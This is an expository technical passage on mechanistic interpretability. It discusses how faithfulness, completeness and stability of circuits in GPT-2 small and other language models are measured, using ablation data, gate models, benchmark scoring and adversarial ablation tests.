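To test a circuit's faithfulness, an experimenter ablates everything outside it at once and measures the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's. This gap is the noising effect of the whole ablated set, and by the multi-component theorem of the third view it includes every interaction within that set. The indirect object circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which form 6,903 pairs as well as larger groups. A small gap could mean that these heads do nothing, or that their effects cancel. Averaging over prompts can also hide errors, because prompts on which the circuit scores too high offset those on which it scores too low.

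Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit and the other heads, separately and together, on the same 1,000 prompt pairs they used for single heads.

| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. In the paper's sign convention, the interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the two separate losses, or −2.52 before rounding. The convention used here reverses the sign, so the interaction is +2.52, a synergy.

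Whether the other heads help or hurt the model depends on the state of the circuit. Ablating them lowers the score by 1.44 while the circuit works, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. A single faithfulness test can't show this reversal.

In the same figures, switching on the circuit alone adds 2.24 points to the score with every head ablated, and switching on only the other heads subtracts 1.08. Switching on both adds 3.68, which is 2.52 more than the sum of the separate effects. By this accounting, the circuit alone produces 61% of the total effect, and the 2.52 points from its interaction with the other heads exceed its own contribution.

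Ablating all the heads leaves none to carry the original names to the end of the sentence, so the logit difference should average about zero. Removing only the circuit would then leave a score of about −1.1, with the model favouring the wrong name, plausibly because some of the remaining heads still copy names and the wrong name appears twice.

These results also give the completeness gap at both extremes. If K is empty, the gap is the faithfulness gap, and the circuit scores 1.44 below the model. If K is the entire circuit, removing it leaves an empty circuit, which scores 1.08 above what is left of the model. The gap changes sign somewhere in between, so an experimenter who tested a subset near that point would find the circuit almost perfectly complete.

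### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

The loss of 1.44 is 39% of the heads' total effect, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 13% for the same 26 heads. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled them at every token.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define such a test:

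- the size of the parts, from whole layers to single neurons or features
- whether to ablate a component, an edge or a longer path
- what to put in place of the missing activation
- whether to ablate at all tokens or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the earlier studies it compares made all of these choices the same way. A statement such as "the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the choices, and percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

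Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is minimal. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model, matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the study also found that removing the edges of the indirect object circuit had more impact than removing every edge in the model.

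### What noising and denoising miss

Chen and colleagues use their AND, OR and ADDER gates to explain why circuits come out incomplete. Suppose the score is

(A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

and all four inputs are on, so the score is 2. As with the small functions, noising one input at a time finds the AND but misses the OR, and denoising does the reverse. Both find the inputs of an ADDER.

How much a noising method misses depends on how it searches. A greedy search such as ACDC keeps one edge of the OR, whichever it tests last. EAP scores each edge separately in the intact model, so it gives both a score of zero and keeps neither.

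The smallest circuit then depends on which criterion the researcher wants it to meet.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The smallest faithful circuit must include both edges of the AND but only one edge of the OR, so a search for it leaves out backups by design. Under the removal definition, the smallest complete circuit must include both edges of the OR but only one of the AND.

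Chen and colleagues remedy this by running noising and denoising together. They tested the combination in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the Greater-Than task and a grammatical agreement task. At equal numbers of edges, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. On the indirect object task with 1,000 edges, this variation fell by about 90 edges for a method that learns which edges to keep, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the theory, since a search that keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR should give different circuits on different runs. But the combined circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes their advantage hard to demonstrate.

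### Whether real edges behave like gates

Chen and colleagues label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing two AND edges changed the predictions about as much as removing one, removing one OR edge changed them little, and removing two ADDER edges changed them clearly more than removing one. The labelling almost guarantees the result for single OR edges, because noising had already failed to find them. The comparisons between removing one and two edges are better evidence that the labels describe something real.

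The labels still depend on a threshold. Name mover 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294. If we applied the same rule to heads, 9.9 would be part of an ADDER at a threshold of 0.2 and part of an OR at 0.4. Chen and colleagues recognise the related problem that some ADDER edges will look like AND edges if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one. They deal with it by giving the two circuits about the same number of edges.

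That solution limits what the labels can show. The noising circuit consists of the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit consists of the OR and ADDER edges, so if the circuits are equal in size, there must be as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model is doing. Chen and colleagues report that greedy search finds nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while methods that learn which edges to keep find many more ADDER edges. The greedy search result follows partly from making the circuits equal in size, and the difference between the methods is another reason not to treat the proportions as a property of the model.

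Some components don't fit any of the three gates. As defined, no gate allows an input to lower the output, but the negative name movers lower it. Head 9.6 helps in the corrupted run and hurts in the clean one. If three heads act by majority vote, even the combined method could miss all of them, since neither kind of patching detects them. The gates are a good guide to why a search leaves out backups, but they are too simple to describe a circuit fully.

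A circuit can also lose necessary parts for reasons unrelated to gates. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that EAP dropped some of the S-inhibition heads from the indirect object circuit when it had to remove about 94% of the edges, which they attribute to the heads' low individual importance. But head 8.6, one of the four, has one of the largest noising effects when measured exactly, so the cause may be the gradient estimate, or splitting one head's effect among many edges. Gu and colleagues kept all four heads by using EAP only for a lenient first round of pruning and then learning which of the remaining edges to keep.

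### Completing a circuit

Conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more after a chosen set has gone, offers another way to fill the gaps. Gong and colleagues tested whether it makes the indirect object circuit more complete. Let S be the three name movers and Ω the set of all heads. The response of a circuit to losing S is

r(C) = F(C) − F(C∖S)

and its incompleteness is |r(Ω) − r(C)|, the difference between the full model's response and the circuit's. Written out, this is the size of the interaction between the name movers and all the heads outside the circuit. It is zero if the heads left out contribute the same amount whether or not the name movers are working.

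| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads of largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness, doing slightly better than the documented backups. The heads in the last row reduce it further, but they match the backups poorly. Gong and colleagues ablated each set along with the name movers and compared the logit difference with that from ablating the true backups. The sets in the last two rows were off by 0.99 and 1.71 points respectively, while eight random heads were off by 1.24. A lower incompleteness score therefore doesn't prove that a researcher has found the right components. The score depends on a single number measured with a single set removed,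 and many additions could bring that number closer to the target.

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with induction heads in eight other models from six families. The heads their method added outperformed random additions in all eight models, but outperformed the next-strongest induction heads in the same model, a harder comparison, in only five. The method evidently finds relevant heads in other models, but it is not clearly better than choosing heads by their known role.

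### How stable a discovered circuit is

Even when a circuit passes these tests, the edges it includes may depend on the prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge on individual indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean.

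An average can still be reliable with this much variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts brings the standard error down to 5% of the mean. The list of edges that a method selects from the scores can be less reliable, because small changes in score can move edges across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets for each task, found a circuit on each, and compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that score, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

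Fresh datasets from the same source gave more stable results than resampling, averaging 0.790, and paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799. This is surprising, because new prompts should produce at least as much variation as resampled ones. The averages aren't fully comparable, since the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. The resampling figure may also overstate the instability that a researcher with new data would see.

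Changing the method's settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a 10-edge circuit that shared only about three edges with the 28-edge reference circuit. On the indirect object task, however, the circuits in the same comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit would be.

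Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much their circuit changes under resampling, justify their settings, and vary the corrupted prompt. They acknowledge that their measure counts every edge equally, so a core of the circuit could be stable while minor edges change. In a model with many backups, we should expect some variation even from a perfect search, because several circuits are equally faithful.

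### One dataset, several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts also assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts: adding numbers, and remembering which object is in which box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contained 5% of its edges. The score is

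f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model gets 1. For the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, the figures above give 0.61.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks, though each task's own circuit fails on the other task. The mixed circuit is mostly a union of those two circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore not evidence that the dataset involves a single mechanism.

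The same thing can happen within what a person would call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for instance by changing active sentences to passive ones or adding a third person, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. None of the seven pairs for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The 7 pairs that transferred in neither direction are stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

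Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their pattern of edge scores, then finding a circuit for each group, with the groups treated as hypotheses to test. *Beyond Patching* instead averages gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, looks for directions that the averaged gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. This method needs no corrupted prompts, and its top ten heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But averaging over paraphrases assumes that the model processes them in the same way, which Rai and colleagues found reason to doubt. Like other gradient methods, it would also have difficulty finding a dormant backup.

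### What a benchmark rewards

*MIB* compares methods by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It plots f against size and computes two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards methods for finding components that improve performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits for matching the full model and penalises them for exceeding it. Leaving out components like the negative name movers can improve the first score but may worsen the second, because the circuit may then outperform the full model.

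Both scores come from joint ablations, so they reflect interactions that single-edge scores miss. Missing these interactions may be one reason exact patching of single edges did so unevenly. On the indirect object task, its distance from the full model was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the smallest of any method, but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the best method's distance was 0.01. *MIB* also gives a simpler explanation, that exact patching is slow and so used fewer examples.

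Neither score rewards completeness. If two interchangeable routes can produce a behaviour and each uses 1% of the edges, a method that finds only one of them reaches f = 1 with a circuit of 1%. A method that ranks the edges of both routes equally may need nearly 2%, so it scores worse even though it finds more of the mechanism. *MIB* avoids this problem in one model, which its designers trained to contain a known circuit, by checking which edges each method selects. For ordinary models, a good score supports a claim that the components are enough to produce the behaviour with the benchmark's prompts and replacements, but not a claim that no other components can produce it.

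### Ablations chosen by an adversary

A stricter test keeps the circuit intact and checks that the behaviour survives no matter which of the other components are ablated. An ordinary faithfulness test checks only the case where all of them are ablated. Suppose there are two heads outside the circuit, and one adds 5 to the score while the other subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so a circuit without them looks faithful, but ablating only one changes the score by 5.

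In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), working at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. Their method requires that the pieces marked as unimportant be removable, fully or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try, so an adversary uses gradients to search for the most damaging one.

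In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Braun and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible for this prediction, with and without the adversary.

| Treatment of the other pieces | 6 pieces, found without the adversary | 150 pieces, found with it |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

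By the ordinary test, six pieces are enough to predict "her". The adversary shows that the pieces left out can still ruin the prediction, so they aren't irrelevant. The second column also suggests this, since the six pieces make "her" more likely than the full model does. Braun and colleagues explain that the small set leaves out the pieces that suppress other predictions. Random ablations did not reveal this, which suggests that sampling random combinations is a weak test of whether components can be ignored.

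The 150 pieces aren't a full account either, since the adversary still lowers the probability below the model's own. The decomposition as a whole also withstands only a limited search. The adversary had moved the model's predictions by a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160, by which point the decomposition had failed completely.

An explanation may not need to survive an unlimited adversary. Partial ablations can put a model in states that no prompt would produce, and damage in such a state may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Braun and colleagues agree that complete robustness may be undesirable. It is an open question how strong the adversary should be, so a result of this kind needs to state how long the search ran. An attack proves that some combination matters if it succeeds, but if it fails, we learn only that the search didn't find one.

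### What the scores leave open about mechanism

The fourth claim, about how the components work together, needs different evidence. Path patching can distinguish the relay from the gate in the third view, but coalition scores cannot if B recomputes its output whenever A is ablated. Both arrangements then work only when A and B are both on, so they have the same score for every coalition and the same Shapley values, Sobol indices and interaction terms derived from those scores.

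Even path patching identifies only the route an effect takes through the network, not the information carried along it. Wang and colleagues could call head 9.9 a name mover because they also examined where it attends and what it writes. They could not have derived that description from a credit score, however accurate.

### The case for partial accounts

Few circuits would pass all of these tests, but a partial account can still be useful. The six pieces in the princess example failed against the adversary, yet they also produced "her" after "The lady lost". Removing one of them from the full model changed the model's prediction to "his". Someone who knew only those six pieces would know where the model gets the gender from and could use this to change its answer.

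The same holds for the indirect object circuit. It leaves out heads that matter, and three of its supposed backup heads don't respond when the name movers fail. But it is still a good account of how the model detects the repeated name and passes that information on, and later measurements of pairs of heads mostly fit that account.

The defence works only if researchers state what they measured. The evidence supports the claim that 26 heads alone recover 61% of the logit difference that all the heads produce, on prompts from the original templates and with the other heads' activations taken from prompts with three new names. It does not support the stronger claim that "these 26 heads explain indirect object identification". Researchers could also report that removing the 26 heads from the intact model reduces the logit difference more than removing every head does. This result concerns the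 circuit in the working model, while the 61% figure concerns it in isolation, so neither can replace the other.

Some uses need more evidence than this. Méloux and colleagues point out that people increasingly propose these methods for safety audits, where an unstable circuit could create false confidence. To find out whether a model can still produce a behaviour without the circuit, an auditor has to remove the circuit and search for backups, on the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use.
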